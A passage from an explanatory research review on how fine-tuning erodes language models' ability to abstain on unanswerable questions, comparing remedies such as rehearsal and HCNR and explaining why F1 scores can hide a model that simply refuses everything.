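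The tax was also far larger than the one- or two-point loss in the Tülu models. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since Shi, Zhao and Song counted only an exact "I don't know", whereas AbstentionBench also accepted caveats and requests for clarification. The training data differed too, and the Tülu models had just been through preference training that increased abstention.

### Recovering refusals after fine-tuning

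Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers can also make a model refuse less. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that the model can still recognise what it doesn't know but has stopped expressing it. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to distinguish answerable questions from ones with false premises, and these probes still worked well on a version fine-tuned on HotpotQA. Refusals also returned after only 60 training updates on refusal examples.

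The proposed repair, HCNR, changes only part of the model. It selects the neurons that fine-tuning altered most from among those that matter for honest refusals but not for the new task. It resets them to their values from before the fine-tuning, then adjusts them to work with the rest of the fine-tuned network. This requires a copy of the earlier weights.

The table compares HCNR with two other remedies. F1 combines the share of refusals that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions the model refused. The gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

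| Remedy | False premises: F1 | Gap | Invented concepts: F1 | Gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 23.3 | 35.5 | 13.8 | 30.7% |
| Rehearsal | 67.1 | 2.3 | 67.0 | 1.4 | 29.2% |
| Training on refusal examples | 68.6 | 20.9 | 68.3 | 8.9 | 27.1% |
| HCNR | 68.3 | 17.6 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 30.3% |

F1 alone is misleading because it makes every remedy appear to work. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that refuses everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Rehearsal, which usually means mixing earlier training data back in, scored almost exactly that, so it had evidently taught the model to refuse nearly every question.

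Training on refusal examples also raised F1 on these two tests while reducing the gap. The quick recovery after 60 updates may therefore be mostly a higher base rate of refusing, at least on questions with false premises, which the researchers used to demonstrate the recovery. The probes are better evidence that the internal signal survived, although questions with false premises are often oddly worded, and a probe could detect the wording rather than the model's knowledge.

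HCNR does better on this stricter measure, widening the gap on four of the five test sets and narrowing it only on the questions with false premises. It reduced accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly.

To measure how well a trained behaviour survives further fine-tuning, a developer also needs to measure how much the original model changes under the same fine-tuning. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) includes this control, though it studies the tendency to follow cues in a prompt rather than uncertainty. The researchers gave models trained to resist cues another 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the original model also became more likely to follow cues after the same fine-tuning. When the researchers subtracted that change, they found no clear loss for any of the Gemma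 training methods.

The experiments on refusals started from publicly released base and chat models, so they measured the loss of whatever abstention those models already had. They didn't test whether abstention trained with a method such as CRaFT or Reinforced Hesitation survives later fine-tuning on unrelated work. The nearest evidence is from Son and colleagues, whose models kept their knowledge-based refusals through later safety training. But the safety training also taught refusals, so it may have helped preserve the earlier ones.

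Scaffolds, too, can become less effective after later training. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), a probe-based method's correct-abstention rate at the strictest setting fell from 67.9% to 61.9% after further training adapted the model's answers.
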